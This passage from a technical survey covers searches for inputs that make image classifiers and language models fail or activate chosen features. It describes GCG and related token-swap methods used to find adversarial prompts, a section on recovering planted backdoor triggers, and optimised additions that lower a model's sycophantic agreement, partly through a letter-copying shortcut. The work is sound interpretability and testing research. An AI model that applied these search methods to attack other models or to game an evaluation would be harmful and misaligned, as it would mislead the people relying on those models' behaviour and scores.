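If the seed is a 7, a candidate that the network also labels 7 is useless, however close it is to the seed. If two candidates are labelled 9, at distances of 3 and 5 from the seed, the closer one ranks higher. In each round the program keeps the ten best codes and makes new ones by joining the first part of one code to the second part of another. It then adds small random changes and resets some of the numbers to the seed's values to keep the result close to the seed. The search uses only the network's answers, so it doesn't need gradients or any other access to the network.

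Kang and colleagues compared SINVAD's images with those from two standard attacks that alter pixels. They took 100 seed images from MNIST and 100 from a set of handwritten letters, and altered each with SINVAD and with each attack, giving four versions including the original. About 300 people per collection rated how much an image resembled each of two classes, from 1 to 5. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so an image rated 3 as a 7 and 3 as a 9 scores 5, and one rated 5 and 1 scores 1. SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four for 55 per cent of the digits and 58 per cent of the letters. Its images were no less digit-like or letter-like overall. The two ratings for SINVAD's digits added up to 6.12 on average, against 6.24 for real images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

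Kang and colleagues take the confusion as a sign that the search stays among realistic images. A program that can't add meaningless noise can confuse a good classifier only by drawing something that really is ambiguous. But this ambiguity is also the method's main weakness as a source of failures, because if people can't tell whether an image is a 7 or a 9, a network that answers 9 has not clearly made a mistake. Pixel attacks usually leave the original digit legible, so the network's new answer is plainly wrong.

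Ambiguous images help identify which classes a network tends to confuse. Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, and counted how often a search starting from one digit could reach the other label. With up to 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the search's success rate correlated with the amount of swapping at 0.877, compared with 0.525 for the error rate on ordinary test images.

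The search also depends on how well the autoencoder reproduces images. A ten-class classifier of small photographs was right on 67.4 per cent of the originals. Its accuracy fell to 59.5 per cent when a large autoencoder had encoded and decoded the photographs, and to 32.6 per cent when a simple one had. Some failures would therefore appear before the search changed anything. Kang and colleagues add that an autoencoder rarely generates what was rare in its training data. If the training data includes few faces from some ethnic group, the search will seldom test the network on such faces.

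### One step towards another class

SINVAD needs many rounds for each image. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) replaces them with a single step. Its program, LATTE, encodes the seed and an anchor, which is an image from another class, and moves a set distance from the seed's code towards the anchor's. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed list of code values that the model learned in training, and decodes those entries into an image. Using different anchors produces many different images from one seed.

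Duan and colleagues report that, with a budget of 10,000 images per seed, LATTE found 2,982 failures in a digit classifier, SINVAD found 322 and Mimicry found 2,451. Mimicry blends the codes of images from different classes and refines the blend over many rounds. LATTE took 8.7 seconds, SINVAD 11.8 and Mimicry 38.3. In a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, LATTE found 6,137 failures, SINVAD 942 and Mimicry 5,614. Duan and colleagues point out that they compared whole systems with different generative models, so LATTE's lead may not come from its search method alone.

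They count any change from the network's original answer as a failure, though they acknowledge that such a change is not definitely an error. The largest step they allow goes halfway to an image of another class, so a 3 being changed towards an 8 may no longer be a 3. To check, they used a separate vision model to measure how far each image had moved from its seed, with 0 meaning no change. The average for digits was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. LATTE's images therefore stayed closest to their seeds by this measure, which doesn't establish that they kept their labels.

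### Failures that are both varied and realistic

A simulator avoids the problem of uncertain labels because it renders each image from a scene whose contents are already known. But its images may look artificial, and a network that fails on them might still do well on a real street. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, combined a simulator with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

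DESIGNATE tests a network that labels every pixel of a street picture as car, road, building and so on. The search changes only the position and direction of a simulated car. The simulator uses these to produce a map of what each pixel should show, and the GAN turns the map into an image resembling a photograph of a European city. The network under test then labels this image, and the program compares its labels with the map. The first score is the number of pixels the network correctly labels as car, divided by the number labelled as car in the map, the network's output or both. If the network finds 80 car pixels, misses 20 and wrongly adds 20, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

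A search for low scores alone could return the same difficult street corner hundreds of times. DESIGNATE therefore gives each new image a second score, 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance from the most similar image in an archive. The program calculates this distance from the activations the images produce in another image classifier, not from their pixels, because a slight turn of the car would change almost every pixel without changing the situation. Lower is better for both scores. The program ranks a candidate highest if no other is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. An image with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore beats one with 0.4 and 0.3, but it neither beats nor loses to one with 0.2 and 0.4. The search keeps 12 candidates at a time and runs for 100 generations.

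Some images would produce low scores for uninteresting reasons, so the program gives them a 2, which is worse than any real score. This happens if the car is off the road, if no other car is visible or if cars fill 40 per cent or more of the picture. The GAN can also fail to draw a car that is in the map. To catch this, the program also runs the network on the simulator's picture, and rejects the GAN's version if it scores more than 0.1 lower than the simulator's. But a real weakness that shows up only in realistic pictures would cause the same drop, so the rule may also reject some of the failures that the GAN was meant to reveal.

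Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with random search, the same search without a GAN, and two earlier tools. They report that DESIGNATE found more varied images and that the network was less accurate on them. Retraining on these images raised the network's accuracy by eight percentage points. Compared with raw-pixel mutation, the method can create new street scenes and has a correct answer for each pixel, but it needs a simulator, a GAN trained on suitable photographs, and filters designed for each application. The later *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) covers tests for which no correct answers are available.

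### Keeping generated images typical

A generative model can also draw malformed images, especially from unusual codes. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simple remedy called truncation, which pulls every code towards the average code:

new code = average + ψ × (code − average)

The parameter ψ multiplies the distance between each number in the code and its average. If a number is 3 and its average is 1, then ψ = 0.6 changes it to 2.2. At ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and lower values make the images more typical but more alike. Merabishvili and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a GAN with separate controls for coarse and fine features. For each setting they collected 25 images that changed a classifier's prediction, and two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class.

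For handwritten digits, 11 of the 25 images were valid without truncation (ψ = 1), 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. For small colour photographs, the counts were 13, 17 and 16. Pictures of clothing gained less because 23 of 25 were already valid. A measure of visual variety among the valid digits fell from 0.194 at ψ = 1 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. Truncation does seem to help for digits, but with so few images, a difference such as 20 against 17 could easily be chance.

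Most of these searches fixed ψ in advance and mixed in features of another class until the answer changed. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ alone until the answer changed. For clothing, this gave 25 valid failures from 93 starting codes, or 26.8 per cent, while the best mixing search reached 13.0 per cent. The best mixing searches did better on the other data, with 9.31 against 3.80 per cent for digits and 13.5 against 6.01 per cent for photographs.

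Truncation excludes some of the unusual images that a tester may want most, though a search over raw pixels could in principle still reach them.

### Changing one feature at a time

When a search changes a whole latent code, testers can't tell which part of the picture caused a new answer. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, change one of their StyleGAN's 9,088 controls at a time. A single control may mainly affect the eyebrows, the lighting or the presence of glasses. They chose a StyleGAN because autoencoders tend to give poor images, and diffusion models are slow and have less separable controls. Others use diffusion models, which *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes as increasingly prominent in this field because they generate such good images.

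Chen and colleagues' program, DETECT, first estimates which controls affect the network's answer most. It changes each of these and keeps those that lower the network's score for its answer by more than 40 per cent. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then compares the images before and after and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a network that detects glasses, removing the glasses is relevant but raising the eyebrows is not. A large effect from an irrelevant change means the network relies on something it should ignore. For relevant controls, DETECT looks for the smallest change that flips the answer.

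They tested two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces, with accuracies of 99.70 and 99.17 per cent. The share of influential controls that were relevant to the task was 65 per cent for the first, a ResNet50, but only 41 per cent for the second, a vision transformer called SWAG. The ResNet50 also responded to irrelevant features such as eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG to face width and lighting. The accuracy figures did not reflect this difference. However, the controls are not perfectly separate, so one that mainly moves the eyebrows may also shade the glasses slightly.

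DETECT's edits were also smaller than Mimicry's. On the glasses task, its images had an average structural similarity of 0.73 to the starting image, against 0.42 for Mimicry, and each took about 1.3 seconds to produce, against 97. For a car detector, however, Mimicry's images came closer to the point where the detector's answer changes. DETECT is limited to features that its generator has learned to control. Raw-pixel mutation doesn't have this limit, but testers can't use it to attribute a failure to a particular feature, such as the eyebrows.

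Its best results used gradients, which the program traced back through the network and the generator to choose which controls to change. Without gradients, it had to change each of the 9,088 controls in turn and run the network each time. This took 140 seconds instead of 6, and changing the selected controls lowered the network's score by an average of 0.06 instead of 0.58.

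## Searching for text that triggers a chosen feature or response

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed list. For the OPT models, which Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni examined in *Unnatural language processing* (2023), the list has 50,265 entries. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes everything else from these embeddings. A program can follow a gradient to shift an embedding slightly, just as it would change a pixel. Unlike the changed pixel, which can still appear in an image, the shifted embedding belongs to no token, so it can't be typed as text.

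Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used a small model trained on image captions. They optimised the embeddings without requiring them to match real words, then looked for the nearest real words. The average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Swapping in those words changed the input so much that most of the gain in activation disappeared.

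Giving every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position, then gradually concentrating the weight on one word, worked better. For one unit, the five-word phrase in the captions with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. The search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.46. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that attempts to use this kind of method on the larger model BERT failed. Later researchers mostly kept one whole token at each position and used the gradient only to decide which swaps to try.

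### Estimating every swap from one gradient

A program can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in use is 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the program can compute a gradient for the list itself. That gradient has an entry for every token that could stand in the position, including those that are absent. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to estimate the effect of replacing symbol a with symbol b:

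estimated change = gradient entry for b − gradient entry for a

"HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification" looks mainly for single-character changes that make a classifier mislabel news articles. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from 57 per cent "World" to 95 per cent "Sci/Tech".

With the OPT vocabulary, a 12-token prompt has 12 × 50,264, or about 603,000, possible single-token swaps. Measuring the effect of every swap takes about 603,000 runs of the network, while estimating all the effects takes one run and one gradient computation.

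However, the estimate is only reliable for tiny changes to the embedding, and swapping one token for another makes a large change. Suppose a feature responds to phrases that introduce an example, and each embedding has two numbers, u and v. Its activation is 3u − u² + v, and the current token, "table", has the embedding (0, 0). The gradient there is (3, 1), so the estimated change for any other token is 3u + v.

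| Replacement | Embedding (u, v) | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| exam | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| example | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| instance | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| lamp | (−1, 4) | 1 | 0 |

A program that used only the estimate would choose "exam" and get no improvement. If it also ran the network on the two candidates with the best estimates, it would find that "example" is better.

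Security researchers published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes its loop. The program starts from a random prompt and computes the one-hot gradient to estimate the effect of each possible token swap. It picks a position, draws replacements at random from the tokens with the best estimates, and runs the network on each resulting prompt. It then keeps the best prompt and repeats. Because it changes one token at a time and keeps only the best result, it can miss a pair of swaps that would help together but not separately.

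Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidates. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten partly altered texts at a time, and this fooled the classifier more often than a greedy search did, especially when they required a confident wrong answer. A later method, BEAST, uses beam search without gradients. It extends each prompt in the beam with tokens that are likely to come next according to the language model, scores the longer prompts and keeps the best. Cardoso and colleagues ran it with a beam of 128 prompts and 32 extensions of each, or 4,096 candidates per step. BEAST only adds tokens to the end, so if a feature responds to a single word and the program measures the activation at the last token, the search may just repeat that word, even when improving the earlier words would have worked better.

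### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Prompts that these token-swapping searches optimise for activation alone are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore changed the objective to include fluency, meaning how natural the text is. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

where t is the prompt, f(t) is the activation of the chosen feature, and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy. To compute H(t), the program takes the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it, and averages the negative logarithms. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 have values of 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and an average of 2.53. Lower values mean more predictable text. In the training data of Pythia-12B, the language model they studied, passages of 12 tokens averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson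 and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary text.

The weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency. Since the right value differs between features, the program uses several at once:

1. It starts with eight random prompts and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, it computes the one-hot gradient of the whole objective and lists the 512 best-looking tokens for each position.
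3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped for one on the list.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each value of λ.
5. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, to escape from dead ends. It stops after 300 rounds.

The main example is a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". The table gives four of the prompts that EPO found, with the objective calculated for two values of λ.

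| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Objective, λ = 0.1 | Objective, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 | 7.38 | 1.21 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 | 8.13 | 1.60 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

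None of the four prompts is better than another on both fluency and activation, so they form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. A fifth prompt, with a cross-entropy of 3.81 and an activation of 6.71, is off the curve because the first row is better on both measures. The last row has the highest objective when λ is below about 0.66, and the first row does when λ is above that. The middle two never have the highest objective, so optimising a weighted sum can miss useful compromises.

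The search also found triggers that few people would think to try, including the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish "ejemplo", and "ie" next to "example". Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases of this kind, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. Someone whose search ended at 4 could therefore have misjudged what the neuron does. Searches can end that low, since the highest activation in each of 60 runs from different random starts ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

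Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with scanning 100 million tokens of training text. The targets were random directions in the model's activations. EPO reached higher values without restrictions on its text, but the scan did slightly better when EPO was limited to text with a cross-entropy below 6. For these targets, EPO's advantage came from text unlike the training data.

The search can also target a response instead of an internal feature. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that made "dog" the most likely next token. They had to reject every prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often repeated the word. With this rule, the search found "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which made "dog" the model's top prediction.

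Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, searched for prompts that activate latent features rather than neurons. Most prompts were consistent with the dataset examples that activated the features most strongly. However, the fluency term had the side effect of favouring word fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the start of prompts, because the model assigned them high probability as first tokens. Putting the model's usual chat opening before each prompt fixed this. For a feature that responds to "quite", some of the strongest prompts mostly repeated the word.

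### Measuring activation and fluency together

With so many possible trade-offs, a method can look good simply because its developers report the prompts that suit it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test with 715 tasks. Of these, 205 require activating a latent feature, 500 require rewriting a sentence in a short story so that a different word becomes the likely continuation, and ten use models with planted triggers.

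A result counts in the main comparisons only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, a range Graham and colleagues chose to match human-written text. Very low values often mean that a prompt repeats the same word. To check the measure, they had five people rate the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. The sentences came from several methods, some of which produced far more fluent text than others, and this makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation doesn't establish that cross-entropy can distinguish between two passable sentences, or that 9 is the right cut-off. "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" scored 7.68 under Pythia, which would be inside the range if the benchmark's models scored it similarly.

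Graham and colleagues also tried to improve EPO, which can get stuck when a better prompt requires several changes at once. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a few others chosen at random, and a second model fills in the rest.

Here is how often each method produced a higher activation than its competitors, counting only prompts in the accepted range:

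| Method | Against EPO | Against GCG | Against GPT-4o alone | Against the strongest dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The benchmark has 205 features, but the paper's appendix reports almost identical figures for a subset of 102, so the results probably cover only that subset. EPO-Inpainting's lead over EPO is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 50.5 to 69.6 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have far surpassed it, so its low score is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same instructions.

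Searching helped most where nobody knew exactly what the feature responded to. One feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features. GPT-4o followed the description and failed, while the EPO-based searches showed that the feature mostly responds to the number 1. On the stories, however, GPT-4o beat EPO in 87.5 per cent of cases. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4o knew the target word and EPO had only the gradient. Still, someone who can describe the desired text in words may not need a gradient search.

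### Solutions that nobody intended

One of the stories is about a young politician who proposes a healthcare plan. It ends with experts finding the plan "sound", and the search has to make "rash" more likely by rewriting a sentence in the middle. Graham and colleagues expected a sentence about haste or poor preparation. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the model raised the probability of "rash" in its medical sense. This met the search's objective, which was to make the word more likely regardless of its meaning.

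Graham and colleagues then inspected a random sample of 20 stories. In eight, EPO had inserted the target word into the sentence. In one it used a second meaning of a word, and in one it reversed the story with a conjunction. For example, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system made "vulnerable" a more likely ending than "secure". EPO-Assist inserted the target word in two of the 20 stories and used neither of the other shortcuts.

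A program can easily reject sentences that contain the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", but a rule against second meanings is much harder to write. Whether a shortcut is a problem depends on the purpose of the search. If a feature responds to a word's spelling rather than its meaning, a prompt that exploits this reveals something about the feature.

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) reports a less visible shortcut. Saini and colleagues used EPO to find short additions to a question that stop a model from agreeing with whatever opinion the user has stated. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the agreeing answer in 72.48 per cent of cases without any addition, and in about 50 per cent with their best additions, which means no tendency either way. But the agreeing answer often had the label A, and some of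 the additions contained the letter b. They think the letter makes the model more likely to answer B by copying, which would improve the score without changing how the model handles opinions.

### Looking for planted triggers

The ten models with planted triggers are positive controls, because the behaviour being searched for is known to exist. Graham and colleagues had trained several of them to answer science questions wrongly whenever a certain phrase was present. The task was to recover the phrase from the behaviour. EPO found one-token triggers in 5.1 per cent of attempts and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither recovered a complete trigger of two or three tokens.

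Longer triggers are hard to find because a partial match doesn't improve the score if the model reacts only to the complete phrase. A vocabulary of 50,265 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and all but the correct one would score equally badly. The search sometimes made the model answer incorrectly without the trigger, for example by putting a second question before the original one.

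Another model reacted to a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase, and EPO failed there too. Graham and colleagues then used labelled examples of the trigger situation to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a network's activations whether some condition holds. When they ran EPO again with the probe's direction as the target, the resulting inputs produced the wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases. So EPO could produce suitable text once its objective rose as the text got closer to the trigger. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

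Saini and colleagues also found an internal target more useful than an output target in most of their comparisons. On the agreement test, where a lower rate is better, Llama agreed in 49.86 per cent of cases when they optimised the additions for an internal direction, and in 55.83 per cent when they optimised them for the model's answers. The output target did better with Gemma 3 4B, which agreed in 58.70 per cent of cases, compared with 62.65 per cent for the internal target.

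### How reliable the token search is

Cardoso and colleagues tested these methods on 486 latent features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They divided the feature's activation on each prompt by its activation on the strongest known dataset example. If the example reaches 40 and the prompt reaches 50, the ratio is 1.25. Unlike Graham and colleagues, they did not exclude prompts for poor fluency.

They first tested the accuracy of the gradient estimate on 50 of the features. Improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks of the tokens that GCG tried, whereas with an accurate estimate nearly all of them would have come from the highest-ranked tokens. The largest improvements did tend to be near the top, so the estimate is noisy but still useful. Saini and colleagues got a compatible result when they replaced the gradient's suggestions with random swaps, which left Llama agreeing with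 users in 68.00 per cent of cases instead of about 50.

Results also depend heavily on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 features, many of them difficult. The median gap between the best and worst run from the same start was 20 per cent of the feature's strongest activation in the dataset. For a feature whose strongest example reaches 40, random choices alone would therefore change the result by 8. Starting from text generated by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons.

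Their method, ADAPT, addresses both problems. It begins with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt, so the later steps don't depend on a random start. It then alternates at random between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps to which the language model assigns high probability. ADAPT develops three groups of prompts separately and reserves places for the best prompts in each, so that variants of one early success can't take over the search.

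ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the features, EPO on 78.6 per cent and BEAST on 84.0 per cent. The comparison did not include EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting.

GCG also beat EPO on 63.2 per cent of the features, although it had lost to EPO on 92.4 per cent in ContextBench. The results are compatible because most of GCG's prompts in ContextBench were outside the accepted fluency range and didn't count, whereas Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone. They also used GCG to develop six prompts independently and took the best, but used EPO, with similar effort, to develop related prompts with different levels of fluency.

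Higher activation is useful to a researcher only if the prompt also shows what the feature responds to. Three people, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (obvious and matching the dataset examples). They rated ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG, prompts with stronger activation tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its strongest examples, and it is easier to recognise a known pattern than to work it out from the prompt alone.

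### Whether a good test input has to be fluent

Thompson et al. and Graham et al. both treat fluency as part of what makes an input good. Graham et al. argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use, are harder to detect, and reveal more about the model's mechanisms and about other inputs with the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that models process gibberish differently from ordinary text. Kervadec and colleagues compared human-written and machine-generated prompts on two small OPT models, using factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. The overlap in active units, on a scale from 0 to 100, was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind but only between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) built nonsense prompts that led to nearly the same continuations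 as ordinary ones. The nonsense prompts contained more rare tokens, and a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds from a few activations. But setting those activations to zero changed the outputs for both kinds by about the same amount in most layers, so activations that differ between two prompts are not necessarily the ones that explain the output.

Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency is needed when the target is an internal feature. They argue that a model can produce a given response through many mechanisms, whereas a search for a feature already specifies which part of the model to activate. They added a fluency penalty to GCG at four strengths. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set of features, so the penalty did not help the search escape poor solutions. At a weight of 1.0, the penalty also made no significant difference to how interpretable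 people found the prompts.

This is good evidence against applying a constant fluency penalty from the first step, but not against encouraging fluency in general. ADAPT has a penalty that starts near zero and increases late in the search, and Cardoso and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't test that design. Specifying the feature also doesn't determine how the model comes to activate it. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised pictures can take a different route through the network than photographs do, and the same could happen with text.

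The text a search starts from can also make its results more fluent. Saini and colleagues found that their strongest prompts were often incoherent when the search began with random tokens, but that starting with an ordinary phrase produced more natural ones. One search began with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" and reached "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate of agreement fell from 71.15 to 51.72 per cent.

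Fluency matters most when an experimenter wants to know how a model responds to text that people might actually write. For finding out what a feature detects, even a misspelling like "exmaple" is a useful discovery. In either case, fluency doesn't guarantee the intended meaning. For example, "however" is an ordinary word, but it made the house with new locks "vulnerable".

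## Deciding when to stop the search

The simplest stopping rule ends a search as soon as the target property reaches its threshold, such as the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required of their images. This works well for an image classifier, which gives the same probability every time it receives the same image. The search takes no more steps than it needs to reach the threshold, but the number is unknown beforehand, and the search never ends if no input reaches the threshold. The rule can also miss a better input a few steps further on.

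With a fixed budget, the program runs for a set number of steps and returns the best input found. The amount of computation is known from the start, but the quality of the result is not. A poor result may mean that the property is unattainable or that the budget was too small.

A plateau rule stops the search when the objective has hardly improved over the last several steps. This avoids wasted steps, but a plateau only shows that one search from one starting point has stalled. Thompson and colleagues ran repeated searches for one neuron and found that the result can depend heavily on the random start, so a search that has levelled off may still be far below the highest achievable value of the objective.

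All three rules become less reliable when the same input can give different results.

### Picking the luckiest prompt

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt may trigger a behaviour on one run and not on the next. Experimenters therefore measure the elicitation rate, the share of runs in which the behaviour appears at or above a set score. Suppose an experimenter has 100 prompts, each of which triggers the behaviour on 10 per cent of runs. The experimenter, who doesn't know this, runs each prompt ten times and keeps any that trigger the behaviour four or more times.

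The chance of exactly k hits in ten runs is C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are hits. This gives 34.9 per cent for no hits, 38.7 for one, 19.4 for two and 5.7 for three, leaving 1.28 per cent for four or more. A single prompt fails with probability 0.9872, and all 100 fail with probability 0.9872^100, or 0.276, so the chance that at least one passes is about 72 per cent.

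The experimenter will report that prompt at 40 per cent or more, since nothing lower could pass. In fresh runs, it will trigger the behaviour about 10 per cent of the time, like all the others. The more prompts the experimenter tries, the more likely this mistake becomes:

| Prompts tried, all with a true rate of 10% | Chance that at least one shows 40% or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% |
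| 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Keeping the best prompt instead of setting a threshold has the same problem. Among 100 such prompts, at least one will almost certainly have three or more hits, so the best will appear at least three times as effective as it is. Running each prompt more times reduces the error slowly. With 50 runs each, there is practically no chance that any prompt's measured hit rate reaches 40 per cent, but there is a 92 per cent chance that the best one's is 20 per cent or more.

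Checking the results early makes false successes much more common. Suppose the experimenter also checks after five runs and immediately keeps any prompt with at least two hits, again a 40 per cent hit rate. A prompt's chance of passing rises from 1.3 to 8.5 per cent, and with 100 prompts a false success is almost certain.

### Measuring on fresh runs

The error arises because the experimenter uses the same ten runs to choose the prompt and to estimate its hit rate. They keep only prompts with many hits in those runs, so the runs overstate the rates of the prompts kept. Fresh runs don't affect the choice, so their expected share of hits equals the chosen prompt's true rate.

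The remedy is to search with one set of trials, choose a prompt, and then measure it with another set. In the example, 100 fresh runs would usually give between 4 and 16 hits, and would add only 10% to the 1,000 runs already made.

Fresh runs also identify prompts that really work. Suppose one of the 100 prompts triggers the behaviour half the time. It has an 83 per cent chance of passing the first stage, but on average 1.3 of the other 99 also pass. After 100 fresh runs each, the effective prompt will have about 50 hits and the others that passed will have about 10. The experimenter should report the fresh result for every prompt that passed. If ten prompts with a true rate of 10 per cent reached this stage and the experimenter reported only the best result, the reported rate would be about 15 per cent.

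Existing scores can also give an unbiased figure, as Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* for programs that generate several answers and keep the one a judge scores highest. Applied to the prompts, their method chooses the best prompt using runs 1 to 9 and records its score on run 10. It repeats this with each of the other runs left out in turn, then averages the ten recorded scores. The average estimates how well a selection based on nine runs performs. For a selection based on all ten, Shah and Li prove that no calculation from the existing scores alone is exactly unbiased for every possible pattern of scores. One fresh score of the winner does give an unbiased figure for that selection.

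However, such a figure describes the selection procedure on average. A single fresh run is either a hit or a miss, so it reveals little about any one prompt. Avoiding bias also makes the estimate noisier. In the case Shah and Li analyse, where scores are normally distributed, collecting four times as many scores per candidate only halves the worst-case squared error of the leave-one-out estimate, but it cuts the error of the best biased methods to a quarter.

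Fresh runs remove luck but not grading errors. If the grading program wrongly counts a harmless phrase as the behaviour, the search will favour prompts that produce the phrase, and the program will repeat the error on the new runs. Predicted results cannot replace fresh runs either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that choose a policy from data and then use a statistical model to predict how well it will do. Fitting that model on separate data was not enough to rule out false gains.

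### Stopping a measurement early

Sometimes a result is clear long before the planned runs are finished. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid if the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance, but not if they keep checking and stop when the result looks good. If two models are equally good, an experimenter who checks five times at equal intervals, using the usual 5 per cent significance level each time, has about a 14 per cent chance of finding a "significant" difference.

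Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem in clinical trials, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies one of their methods to AI models. The tester decides in advance how many times to check the results and uses a stricter significance threshold at each check than a single check would need. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6 per cent at each one keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The tester can then stop when, for example, one model is clearly better, the score is clearly above or below a set limit, or a worthwhile difference has become unlikely.

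Arviv and colleagues tried this on the results of 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping when the score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80 per cent. A plateau rule, which stopped when more data would add little precision, reduced it by 44 per cent and made the interval only 0.132 points wider on each side. A plateau rule is safer here than in a search because precision improves predictably with the number of samples, while a search objective can stay level for a long time and then jump.

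A confidence sequence makes it unnecessary to plan the checks. It gives a new interval after every run, and with 95 per cent probability all of these intervals contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one so that an evaluator can check after each question and stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses one for experiments on the inner workings of networks, and gives a simple formula for the distance from the average of n results, each between 0 and 1, to either end of the interval:

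bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the total chance of error that the tester accepts, and δₙ is the part assigned to the nth interval. These parts add up to δ, however long the experiment lasts. For δ = 0.05, the interval after 1,000 runs is ±9.5 percentage points. If the tester had planned exactly 1,000 runs in advance, the same kind of calculation would give ±4.3 points, so with this formula, being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

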